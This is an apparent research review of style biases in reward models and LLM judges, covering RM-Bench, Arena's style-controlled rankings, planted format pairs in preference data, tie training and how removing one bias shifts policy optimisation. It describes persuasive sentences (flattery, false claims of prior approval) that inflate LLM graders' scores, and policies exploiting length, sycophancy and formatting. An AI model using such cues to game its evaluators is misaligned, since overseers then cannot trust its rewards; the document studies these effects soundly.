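*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark for style in reward models, contains 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Every answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The full design would also include a concise version with Markdown. The detailed Markdown answers came first. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make the plain version, and summarised the plain version to make the concise one.

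The correct and incorrect answers each come in three styles, so there are nine ways to pair them. Liu and colleagues arrange the reward model's accuracy on each pairing in a three-by-three matrix and condense it into three averages. The table gives these averages for four of the models, in per cent.

| Reward model | Correct answer has more style | Same style | Incorrect answer has more style |
|---|---|---|---|
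| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Style raises the Skywork model's accuracy by 14 points when it favours the correct answer and lowers accuracy by 28 points when it favours the incorrect one. Most of this asymmetry arises because accuracy has less room to rise from 75% than to fall. In log-odds, the gain is 1.0 and the loss is 1.2. SOLAR is the only one of the top twenty models that did better when the incorrect answer had more style, so it seems to prefer plainer text.

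The first and last columns mix pairs of answers that differ only in length, only in Markdown, or in both. Even the separate cells of the matrix would not isolate the effect of formatting, as the average length of the correct answers shows (measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process).

| Domain | Concise | Detailed, plain | Detailed, Markdown | Added by the Markdown step |
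|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 | 21% |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 | 124% |
| Mathematics | 319 | 500 | 720 | 44% |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 | 6% |

Formatting symbols add some tokens, but not enough to make the safety answers more than twice as long. Removing the formatting also removed some of the content. In the paper's example about Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version of the correct answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom and the poison, and the plain version mentions none of them.

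RM-Bench doesn't include concise answers with Markdown, so it can't identify the interaction (I) between length and Markdown, which is Markdown's effect in a detailed answer minus its effect in a concise one. Suppose a reward model scores the concise, detailed and detailed Markdown versions of an answer at 0, 1 and 1.3. Length then adds 1 in plain text, and Markdown adds 0.3 to a detailed answer. If Markdown would also add 0.3 to a concise answer, the effects are additive. If it would add 1, they compete (I = −0.7), and if it would add nothing, they compound (I = +0.3). Reward models of all three kinds would get identical results on RM-Bench.

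A correction for length alone can offset a preference for formatting on RM-Bench only because the formatted answers there are also the longest. Shinoda and colleagues ran two reward models on RM-Bench after applying an existing correction that subtracts an estimated length term from each reward. The gap between the first and last columns fell from 41.0 points to 2.6 for GRM and from 38.6 points to −20.4 for FsfairX. FsfairX's style bias is not only a length bias, however, since Zhang and colleagues found that it chose the bold version in 95.5% of 200 pairs that were otherwise the same.

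### What regressions on human votes assume

Another approach leaves the answers unchanged and separates the features' effects statistically. An early version, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), dealt only with length. It corrects *AlpacaEval*, a benchmark on which a language model judges chatbots' answers against each other. It fits a regression to the judge's choices and uses it to predict what the judge would have chosen had both answers been equally long. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

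LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for length and Markdown together in the human votes on Chatbot Arena, and the ranking of the chatbots changed. In its usual form, such a regression extends the Bradley-Terry formula with one term per feature:

log-odds that A beats B = difference in chatbot strength + a × difference in length + b × difference in formatting.

On its current site, Arena describes length as the dominant style factor and all the Markdown effects as second order. Among later versions, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* adds loading time. In February 2026, Arena released the code behind its leaderboard as an open-source package, Arena-Rank.

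A formula like this assumes that formatting adds b to the score of every answer, short or long. If that is false, the regression still returns a value for b, which is an average over the answers in the data. Take the competing scores 0, 1, 1 and 1.3 again, in a collection where 40% of the answers are both long and bold, 40% are neither, and 10% have each feature alone. An additive formula fitted to these scores by least squares gives 0.65 for each feature, although each actually adds 1 alone and 0.3 beside the other. The formula predicts 0.07 for the plain answers and 1.37 for those with both features, so it is within 0.07 of the true score for 80% of the collection. The error is larger for the 20% of answers with one feature, where it predicts 0.72 instead of 1.

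Arena also compares the rankings after controlling for length only, Markdown only, and both. These comparisons don't test whether the two effects add, as a two-by-two design would. If controlling for both changes the ranking little more than controlling for length alone, the two features overlap in the data, but the effect of Markdown may still depend on length.

Length dominates the votes, which also seems to contradict the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, where people liked structure but chose the longer version only about a third of the time. This is probably because the length coefficient includes the value of the extra content in longer answers, which a deliberately padded answer lacks. Chen, Chiang and Li make a similar point about their own regression, where the estimated effect of a positive tone could include the effect of the quality that accompanies it.

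People also differ in what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people, comparing only answers to the same prompt. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities participants said they valued. But people who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A single coefficient for length therefore averages over people with different preferences, as well as over formats.

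### Combined cues and language models as judges

The closest thing to a complete two-by-two test uses a language model as a judge, not a trained reward model. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had language models grade incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5, then added sentences meant to sway the grade. They used seven techniques: consistency (claiming that the judge has approved such reasoning before), identity (claiming that a model designed to value logic will naturally agree), flattery, pity, reciprocity, authority and majority opinion.

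The researchers tested every pair of techniques on one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, and emphasise that two techniques can have more than three times the effect of one. Whether the effects add, however, depends on how the pair's effect compares with the sum of the two single effects. The table shows this comparison for the strongest pair, consistency and identity, using the average grades on six sets of problems.

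| Problem set | Grade with neither | Consistency adds | Identity adds | Sum | Both together add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.57 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| MathQA | 3.64 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| MMLU | 3.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| AMC | 3.53 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 3.61 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| SVAMP | 3.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The cues' joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects on all six sets, and on average it is about twice that sum. Each set has at most 100 problems, so the result on any one set could be noise, but the same sign on all six is less likely to be. Other pairs come closer to adding. Reciprocity and consistency have an average joint effect of 0.20, while their separate effects sum to 0.15.

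This is decent evidence that cues can compound, but not that they usually do. Hwang and colleagues report only the ten most effective of the 21 pairs, which are more likely to be pairs that compound. The cues in the other eleven might add or compete. The cues are also unusual. The two strongest are both statements that the judge already agrees, so they may reinforce each other in a way that length and bold text would not. A reward model trained to compare answers might not react at all to sentences addressed to a grader.

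Two other studies of language models offer less direct evidence. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, put several biases into each test item and found that language models did poorly, even though they have become more robust to individual biases. That would be consistent with compounding, but also with several small effects adding up to a large one. The full grid in *BiAxisBias* covers 33,600 responses from seven models, but its factors describe the prompt, such as the task and the sentiment, not the style of an answer. The largest two-way interaction was between task and sentiment, and its size varied about sixfold between models, from 0.019 to 0.113. If style features behave similarly, a result for one reward model may not generalise to others.

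Some studies also use "interaction" to mean the effect that a fix for one bias has on another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares several fixes and finds that their side effects on other biases are small and inconsistent in direction. An earlier version of the analysis showed larger side effects because its measure of verbosity bias did not separate an answer's length from its position in the comparison. Part of the apparent interaction was therefore position bias counted as verbosity bias.

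The same fix can also reduce one kind of bias and worsen another. *Judging the Judges* reports that style bias fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the judges had to reason step by step before deciding. Hwang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to make their judge more susceptible to persuasion, because its justification incorporated the persuasive sentences. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so this is only a hint that the two kinds of bias respond differently.

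### Trained reward models

None of these studies scores all four versions of an answer with a trained reward model, and direct tests of that kind seem to be very rare. The effects of length and bold text need not add, even though the last layer of a standard reward model computes a weighted sum, because that sum is over internal factors. The same is true of the model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which builds the reward as a sum of non-negative factors, most of them close to zero for any given answer. If one factor responds to apparent effort, length and bold text can both raise it, and each can then add less when the other is present.

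*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) allows for interactions in its theoretical analysis. Each feature takes the value +1 or −1, and the learned reward contains a term for every feature and one for every product of two features. For two spurious features whose product has coefficient c, the interaction I equals 4c. The true reward has no terms involving spurious features, so training should bring c to zero along with the single effects. However, the analysis assumes these interactions rather than measuring them in a real reward model.

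The closest experiment on trained reward models varies the training data instead of the answer. Zhang and colleagues started with preference data that had no bold text or lists, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer differed only in having one of these features. For each feature, they measured how often each reward model chose the version with it in 200 test pairs.

| Planted pairs, relative to the original data | Chooses bold version | Chooses list version |
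|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.70% bold | 88.0% | Not reported |
| 1.40% list | Not reported | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% list | 83.0% | 80.0% |

One reward model can evidently learn both biases at nearly full strength. The preference for bold text is five points lower when the planted data also contains lists, but with 200 pairs that difference could easily be chance. The two missing entries matter more, because without them we can't tell whether planting one preference also strengthens the other. Because the test pairs vary one feature at a time, the experiment shows that the two biases can coexist, but not how much reward the model would add for a list with bold headings.

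Zhang and colleagues used twice as much planted data for lists as for bold text because the preference for bold text tended to dominate when they planted the two features in equal proportions.

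## How do correlated features compete while a reward model is trained?

Zhang and colleagues noticed that bold text dominated, which may be because it is easier to learn or because the two features competed for credit. In each comparison, training has to attribute the win to some combination of the differences between the two answers. This competition is separate from the interaction term I, because even a strictly additive reward model can credit the wrong features.

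### Many divisions of credit fit the same comparisons

Suppose that in every comparison the longer answer also has more formatting, by exactly the same number of standard deviations. One reward model adds 1 unit of reward per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of formatting. A second adds 0.75 for each, and a third adds nothing for length and 1.5 for formatting. All three predict the same lead in every comparison, so their training losses are identical and would stay identical with more data of the same kind. Their predictions differ only on kinds of comparisons that the data lacks. For example, if one answer is a standard deviation longer than the other but has no extra formatting, the three models score it 1, 0.75 and 0 units higher.

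If the correlation is below 1, data can separate them in principle. At a correlation of 0.6, the leads that the first two models predict typically differ by 0.22 units, and it takes at least about 500 comparisons to favour the right model by odds of 20 to 1. At a correlation of 0.95, the typical difference is 0.08 units and the minimum rises to about 4,000 comparisons. Preference datasets are often larger than that, so two named features would not be much of a problem. But a reward model uses a great many internal features, and some combinations of them hardly vary in the data. Lamparth and colleagues describe the reward as underdetermined whatever the sample size.

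In real preference data, several surface features favour the same answer. Zhang and colleagues analysed 49,865 human-judged comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the others, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research in which the longer answer won 56 to 63% of comparisons across open datasets.

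The way developers collect answers can make this worse. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) analyses datasets in which one strong language model writes every preferred answer and one weaker model writes every rejected answer. Any feature that is more common in one model's answers then predicts the label. If the strong model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 20%, a rule that picks the answer with bold text, and picks at random when both or neither have it, is right 80% of the time. Because the strong model's other distinctive features predict the same label, all these features become correlated with one another across the comparisons.

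### Hiding a feature and balancing it

Suppose judges reward length with a weight of 1 and formatting with a weight of 0.5. Both features are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A linear fit on both features recovers both weights.

If length is left out of the fit, the weight on formatting rises from 0.5 to 1.1, even though the judges have not changed. Answers with one more unit of formatting are on average 0.6 units longer, and the judges reward that extra length too. The fit attributes this reward to formatting, so its weight becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1.

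If the developer instead balances the data by training only on pairs of equally long answers, length can't explain any of the wins, and formatting keeps its weight of 0.5. The table adds two other methods for comparison.

| What the developer does | Weight on length | Weight on formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Fits both features | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hides length | None | 1.1 |
| Trains on pairs matched for length | Not determined | 0.5 |
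| Fits both, then subtracts the length term | 0 | 0.5 |
| Forces the reward to be uncorrelated with length | −0.3 | 0.5 |

These values are exact for linear regression. In a Bradley-Terry model with normally distributed features, hiding length gives formatting a weight of about 1.0 instead of 1.1, because the remaining variation in length acts as noise in the judges' choices.

Hiding a feature shifts its credit to correlated features, while balancing the data on that feature leaves the other weights unchanged. But pairs matched on length contain no information about length, so a reward model trained only on them could keep any existing preference for it. Subtracting the length term after training avoids this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the subtraction leaves the estimated reliance on every other feature unchanged. Their proof covers only the answers used for the estimate,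 not those that an optimised policy later writes.

The last row shows an overcorrection. Long answers tend to have more formatting, which still earns reward, so the fit has to subtract 0.3 for each unit of length to bring the correlation between length and reward to zero. As a result, when two answers have the same formatting, the reward model now gives the shorter one a higher reward.

### When credit leaks from quality

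The hidden feature can be quality itself. Suppose judges reward only accuracy, with a weight of 1, and length has a 0.6 correlation with it. A reward model that can't detect accuracy will give length a weight of 0.6.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, develop a general theory of how spurious features gain weight. They analyse DPO with a policy whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of features, and the same algebra covers an ordinary reward model. As long as the differences in reward stay small, the weights θ at the end of training satisfy

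Σθ = (2/β) μ.

Here μ is the average difference between winner and loser on each feature, and the matrix Σ describes how those differences vary together. Spurious weight in the solution has two sources. Mean bias occurs when winners have more of a spurious feature than losers on average, and leakage occurs when the feature correlates with real quality and receives some of the weight that should go to quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which builds on this analysis, points out that cancelling the average difference in style does not remove the leakage.

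Moya and colleagues conclude that spurious features get some weight even with unlimited data, unless the two terms cancel exactly. This exception matters because it includes the textbook case, where judges follow the Bradley-Terry rule on quality alone and the model can represent quality. Winners are still longer on average in that case, but only because they are better, and the weight on quality accounts for all of the difference.

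Even in the textbook case, the model is biased towards length for part of training. The first step changes each weight in proportion to μ, so the weight on length grows 60% as much as the weight on accuracy. In linear regression with small steps, the weight on length peaks at 0.24, when the weight on accuracy is 0.61, and then falls towards zero. In a similar simulation by Moya and colleagues, the spurious weights overshot their predicted values, drifted down, and were still too high after 15,000 steps. Reward models are often trained only briefly (Zhang and colleagues made a single pass through their data), so some may still have this bias when training ends.

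A lasting bias must have a further cause. Judges may reward the feature for its own sake, or the model may be unable to detect quality. Research on supervised classifiers explains why labels without noise can also produce a lasting bias.

### How an easy feature can suppress a harder one

Under the logistic loss, each comparison's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(lead), where the lead is the winner's reward minus the loser's. This factor is 0.50 when the two rewards are equal and 0.05 when the winner leads by three units. If the model first learns an easy feature that gives the winner a large lead in most comparisons, little gradient remains for learning a harder feature, even one that predicts the winner equally well. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed a theory of it in 2021.

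Hermann and colleagues (2024) later distinguished how predictive a feature is from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can pick it up. A network can rely on a highly available feature more than on a more predictive one.

Suppose that accuracy and length both point to the winner in every comparison, but length is three times as large as accuracy in the model's input. Starting from zero, gradient descent on a linear model increases each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. A feature's contribution to the winner's lead in score is its weight times its size, so length contributes nine times as much as accuracy, or 90% of the lead. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses the same squared size to measure a feature's salience in noise-free data.

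Starvation this severe seems unlikely for length in ordinary preference data, because the longer answer loses roughly 40% of the time and each of those comparisons strongly penalizes a model that relies on length. Severe starvation is more plausible in a dataset built from two fixed writers, where some stylistic habit might identify the winner almost every time.

### The Whac-a-Mole effect

In *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues (2023) tested what happens to one spurious feature, usually called a shortcut in image classification, when another is suppressed. In one of their tests, UrbanCars, a classifier sorts cars into city and country types. Both the background and a second object in the image help predict the type in training. The test measures how much accuracy falls when the background is misleading, and how much it falls when the object is. Mitigating one shortcut made classifiers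 rely more on the other.

However, a larger fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean a larger weight. Alavi shows this in a linear model, which adds up the evidence from the car itself and from each shortcut. Suppose the car counts for 1, the background for 1.5 and the object for 1. If only the background is misleading, the total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. Once training removes the reliance on the object, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier is wrong. The background now causes more errors, though its weight is still 1.5, because the object's evidence, which had happened to offset it, is gone. When both shortcuts mislead, the total improves from −1.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that worst-case accuracy never falls as training covers more shortcuts.

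In simulations of this model, Alavi compared 19,200 combinations of shortcuts and test groups. The direction of the change in accuracy matched the theory in 99.4% of them. When Alavi partly removed the shortcuts, by editing half of the training inputs instead of all of them, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

The background keeps its weight in this model because the two shortcuts are linked only through the label. Among cars of one type, the background gives no information about the object. Length and formatting in the earlier example are directly linked, so hiding one increases the weight on the other. The two mechanisms would look the same in a test that only counts errors.

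Removing a length bias can make a reward model's preference for lists look like a bigger problem, whether or not the weight on lists has changed. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 unit of reward for being correct and 1 for its length, while a wrong answer gets 1.5 for its lists. The correct answer scores 0.5 higher. After a developer removes the length bias, it scores 0.5 lower. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in lists can distinguish the two cases. Their reward difference will be the same as before if the weight on lists has not changed, and larger if weight has moved from length to lists.

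### How little data a format bias needs

By planting pairs in preference data, Zhang and colleagues showed how quickly a reward model can learn to favour a format. They drew 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and varied the number of planted pairs.

With about 100 such pairs, or 0.14% of the data, the reward model chose the version with a list in 71.5% of test pairs, up from 51.0%. Ten times as many pairs raised that share only to 79.5%. The preference for bold text grew more slowly at first. The same 100 pairs raised the share for bold text from 57.5% to 61.0%, 250 pairs raised it to 66.0%, and 500 raised it to 88.0%.

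So few planted pairs are enough because almost nothing in the rest of the data counteracts them. They are a tiny share of the data, but they are the only comparisons in which the format varies. The two answers in each pair are otherwise identical, so no other feature can explain which one won. A natural dataset with the same number of bold winners would probably have a weaker effect, because some bold answers would lose and others would win because they were better answers.

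These figures also suggest a simpler explanation for the dominance of bold text. After training with 500 planted pairs for only one format, the reward model chose that format 88.0% of the time for bold text and 77.5% for lists. Bold text therefore produced a stronger preference from the same number of pairs, even without a competing format. When Zhang and colleagues planted both formats, the pairs for one did not vary the other, so the two features had little credit to compete for. The experiment shows that small imbalances in the data matter, but it doesn't test what happens when two formats usually occur together.

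### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training, which uses ties, or pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. The developer randomly labels one answer in each pair as preferred. If a reward model scores one answer 2 units higher than the other, its average loss over the two possible labels is 1.13, compared with 0.69 if it scored them equally. Training therefore pushes the difference towards zero. Because the answers are equally good, it can do this only by reducing the weight on the spurious features.

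Spurious weights shrink more when the data contains more ties, or when the tied responses differ more in their spurious features. If ties make up 30% of the data and their spurious features vary five times as much as in ordinary pairs, the theory predicts that the spurious weights shrink to about a third of their former size or less. Results in linear models matched this prediction.

In a small neural network with features mixed together, reversing the spurious correlation at test time reduced accuracy to about 25%. Accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, it rose to about 70%.

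The largest test used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other features, including street number, building age and lobby size, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The table gives the accuracy for each kind of training, including one with ties that differed little in these seven features. The figures come from *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' summary of their work.

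| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, small spurious differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large spurious differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties clearly reduced the model's reliance on the spurious features as a group. But the seven features varied together, both in training and in the most effective ties, where one hotel had the most favourable value of every feature and the other had the least favourable. The experiment therefore can't show how much weight the model gave each one, or what would have happened if the ties had varied only one feature.

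The equation for the final weights gives a prediction for what happens when ties are added to the earlier example, which has weights of 1 on length and 0.5 on formatting and a correlation of 0.6. Suppose there are as many ties as ordinary pairs, and the features vary equally in both.

| Ties added | Weight on length | Weight on formatting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Differ only in length | 0.39 | 0.87 |
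| Differ in length and formatting, independently | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Adding ties that differ only in length lowers the model's weight on length. Formatted answers still win in the ordinary pairs, partly because they are longer, so the weight on formatting rises. As more of these ties are added, the weight on length approaches 0 and the weight on formatting approaches 1.1, the same values as if the developer had hidden length from the model. Ties that vary both features reduce both weights.

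This supports the advice in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* to use ties that differ in many ways, including ways that nobody has listed. The transfer of credit can also be useful when length is correlated with accuracy, because ties that vary only length will move some credit from length to accuracy. In a linear simulation with large ties, Moya and colleagues found that the weights on the real features moved about 80% of the way to the values they would have had without spurious features.

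A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), shows that individual ties vary in their effect. A tie does nothing if the model already scores its two answers equally, and some ties increase overall reliance on spurious features. The paper's measure of reliance combines all the spurious features into one number, which can hide a shift from one feature to another. In the example above, fully suppressing length reduces that number from 1.85 to 1.21 while the weight on formatting more than doubles.

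Developers can also reweight the comparisons they already have. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's losses on RM-Bench, then retrained a 9-billion-parameter model on the reweighted data. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the correct answer did. One would expect these nearly equal and opposite changes from a model that relies less on style. But reweighting a comparison also changes how much the model learns from its other features. Accuracy fell sharply on safety prompts that the model should answer, and the researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs.

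### What carries over from image classifiers

Reward models and many image classifiers use a logistic loss, so the arithmetic of hidden and correlated features applies at least approximately to both, but the effects may differ in size. Shortcuts in image benchmarks are usually worthless by design, while length often accompanies real quality, so a reward model that relies less on length may rely more on a better feature. Preference labels are also noisier than labels for cars, which should weaken gradient starvation. However, a reward model starts from a language model that can already recognise lists and bold text, so these features may be highly available from the first training step.

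How correlated features compete is not settled even for supervised models. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce several shortcuts at once, describes the effects of their interactions as unknown, but suggests that a weak shortcut may reduce a model's reliance on a strong one.

The most useful missing experiment on reward models would start by planting two formats in the training data with a known correlation, such as 0.6. Researchers could then balance one format in some training runs, add single-feature ties in others, and use counterfactual pairs to measure the preference for the second format. The linear theory predicts that this preference will change little after balancing and increase after adding the ties. Nobody seems to have tested this on a reward model built from a language model.

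## Why can removing one bias change another when a policy is optimised?

Removing one bias from a reward model can change how much a policy exploits another, even if the model's other weights stay the same and its biases don't interact. Optimisation changes the probability of whole answers, so rewarding one feature also makes the features that tend to occur with it more common.

### Biases that only add up

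Additive biases lower the correlation between reward and quality even before anyone tries to remove one. Suppose a reward model gives quality a weight of 1 and each of several biases a weight of 0.5. All the features have a standard deviation of 1, and the biases are uncorrelated with quality and with one another. With k biases, the variance of the reward is 1 + 0.25k, so its correlation with quality is 1 / √(1 + 0.25k). This correlation is 0.89 with one bias and 0.71 with four. If the four biases correlate with one another at 0.5, it drops to 0.53, because answers that get extra reward for one bias tend to get it for the others too.

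In best-of-n selection, this correlation determines how much quality the developer gains. If the features are normally distributed, the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the average gain in quality is 1.77 standard deviations times the correlation. The gain is 1.77 standard deviations with a perfect reward model, 1.58 with one bias, 1.25 with four independent biases and 0.94 with four correlated ones. Four correlated biases, each half as strong as the preference for quality, can therefore remove nearly half the benefit of selection.

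Removing one of the four biases raises the correlation with quality from 0.71 to 0.76 if the biases are independent, and from 0.53 to 0.63 if they are correlated. On this measure, removing a bias helps about twice as much when the biases are correlated.

### Two biases and one real quality

Lamparth and colleagues use a small model to show what removing a bias does under reinforcement learning. It reduces each answer to three numbers: two spurious features, f1 and f2, and real quality, f3. Across the starting policy's answers, these numbers follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. The matrix Σ contains their correlations, which are ρ between the two biases, σ13 between the first bias and quality, and zero between the second bias and quality. The rewards are

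learned reward = a × f1 + b × f2 + w × f3

true reward = w × f3.

The closed form given earlier is the optimised policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates the proof that no other policy does better. The training objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the closed-form one, and that divergence is zero only if the two are identical.

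Write f for the three features and c for the three weights (a, b, w). The old density is proportional to exp(−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f), and the closed form multiplies it by exp(cᵀf / β). Completing the square gives another normal distribution, with the same matrix Σ and a mean of Σc / β. Optimisation therefore moves the average answer but leaves the spread and the correlations as they were. The new averages are

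- first bias: (a + ρb + σ13w) / β
- second bias: (ρa + b) / β
- quality: (σ13a + w) / β.

Each feature moves because of its own weight and because of the weights on features that it tends to accompany. Removing the first bias by subtracting a × f1 from the reward sets a to zero and leaves b and w alone. The resulting changes are

change in the second bias = −ρa / β

change in true reward = −σ13aw / β.

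Both changes come from correlations in the starting policy's answers.

### Which way the second bias moves

Let a = b = w = 1 and β = 4, with no correlation between the first bias and quality. If ρ = 0.5, removing the first bias lowers the average of the second from 0.375 to 0.25 standard deviations above its starting level. If ρ = −0.5, removing the first bias raises that average from 0.125 to 0.25. Both cases end at 0.25 because only the second bias's own reward is left.

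So when β is fixed, removing the reward for one bias also reduces biases positively correlated with it. Optimisation pressure removed from one feature therefore doesn't have to go to another. Lamparth and colleagues write of pressure being redirected onto correlated features, but their own formula supports this only for negative correlations. Even then, the second bias rises because the reward for the first had been holding it down.

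The correlation between real features can be positive or negative. Praise tends to lengthen answers, so removing a length bias should reduce praise. Consistent with this, Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a policy optimised to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity also increased the other. On the Reddit forum about personal conflicts, however, answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were shorter, so removing a length bias there should make endorsement more common. Removing a length bias could therefore reduce sycophantic praise while increasing sycophantic endorsement.

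Confidence probably behaves like endorsement, because hedges add words. Removing a preference for length should therefore raise confidence, and penalising length should raise it further. Lamparth and colleagues found that confidence rose when they penalised length in real training.

The first bias may not return to its starting level either. At ρ = 0.5, its average falls from 0.375 to 0.125, staying above the starting level because the policy is still rewarded for the second bias, which is correlated with the first. At ρ = −0.5, it falls from 0.125 to −0.125, below where it started. A policy can therefore write longer or shorter answers than it did before optimisation, even though its reward model gives length no weight.

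### Subtracting, hiding and decorrelating

The formulas assume that the developer subtracts the first bias from a finished reward model. Other methods change the remaining weights, as the earlier comparison of length corrections showed. The table applies three of them to length and formatting at ρ = 0.5, with the same weights and β as before. It assumes a linear fit and training data with the same correlations as the starting policy's answers.

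| What the developer does | Weight on length | Weight on formatting | Policy's average length | Policy's average formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Hides length and refits | 0 | 1.5 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| Subtracts the length term | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Makes the reward uncorrelated with length | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.188 |

Hiding length doesn't change how much the policy uses formatting, even though the refitted reward model's weight on formatting rises by half. The added weight is the credit that length used to have, and it makes up for the lost reward. The policy's use of every other feature, including quality, also stays the same as long as the correlations match.

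Only the last of the three methods keeps average length at its starting level. It has to penalise length to do so, and the penalty also reduces formatting.

### When the policy has a fixed budget

The simple picture, in which optimisation pressure moves from a removed bias to the remaining ones, resembles a result in economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that incentives distort effort towards tasks that are easy to measure, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their theory to AI systems. An employee who works a fixed eight hours and is no longer paid for one task can spend that time on the others.

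A KL penalty with fixed β, by contrast, penalises movement away from the starting policy but doesn't fix how far the policy moves. When a reward is removed, the optimised policy can stay closer to the start. In the linear-Gaussian model, the KL divergence is cᵀΣc / (2β²). With the weights above and ρ = 0.5, removing the first bias halves this divergence, from 0.125 to 0.0625.

In the economic models, tasks can also help each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. Here the cost is the KL divergence. Negatively correlated biases are substitutes and positively correlated ones are complements. For example, a policy that already favours long answers can add formatting with a smaller increase in KL divergence.

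A fixed KL budget makes the features compete, much as tasks compete for an employee's eight hours. Suppose the developer adjusts β so that the divergence is always 1. If quality and two biases are uncorrelated and have equal weight, each averages √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. Removing one bias frees part of the budget, so quality and the remaining bias both rise by 22%, to 1.00.

The next table compares the two cases for different correlations between the biases, again with equal weights and a first bias unrelated to quality. Each cell gives the average before and after removing the first bias. (Quality stays at 0.25 throughout when β is 4.)

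| Correlation between the biases | Second bias, β fixed at 4 | Second bias, KL fixed at 1 | Quality, KL fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 → 0.25 | 1.06 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.82 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.125 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| −0.8 | 0.05 → 0.25 | 0.24 → 1.00 | 1.20 → 1.00 |

Under a fixed budget, removing the first bias increases the second unless their correlation exceeds about 0.37. Quality usually rises too, except when the correlation is strongly negative, as in the last row. In that case, the two biases had largely cancelled each other out, which left most of the budget for quality. Once one is removed, the other accounts for half of the movement, so it grows and quality falls. This case is closest to what most people would mean by one bias replacing another.

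Real training can resemble either case. Best-of-n selection ignores the scale of the reward, so it moves the features in the same proportions as a fixed budget does. Some reinforcement learning pipelines divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. In this model, the division keeps the KL divergence at 1 / (2β²) whatever the weights are, so it is equivalent to a fixed budget.

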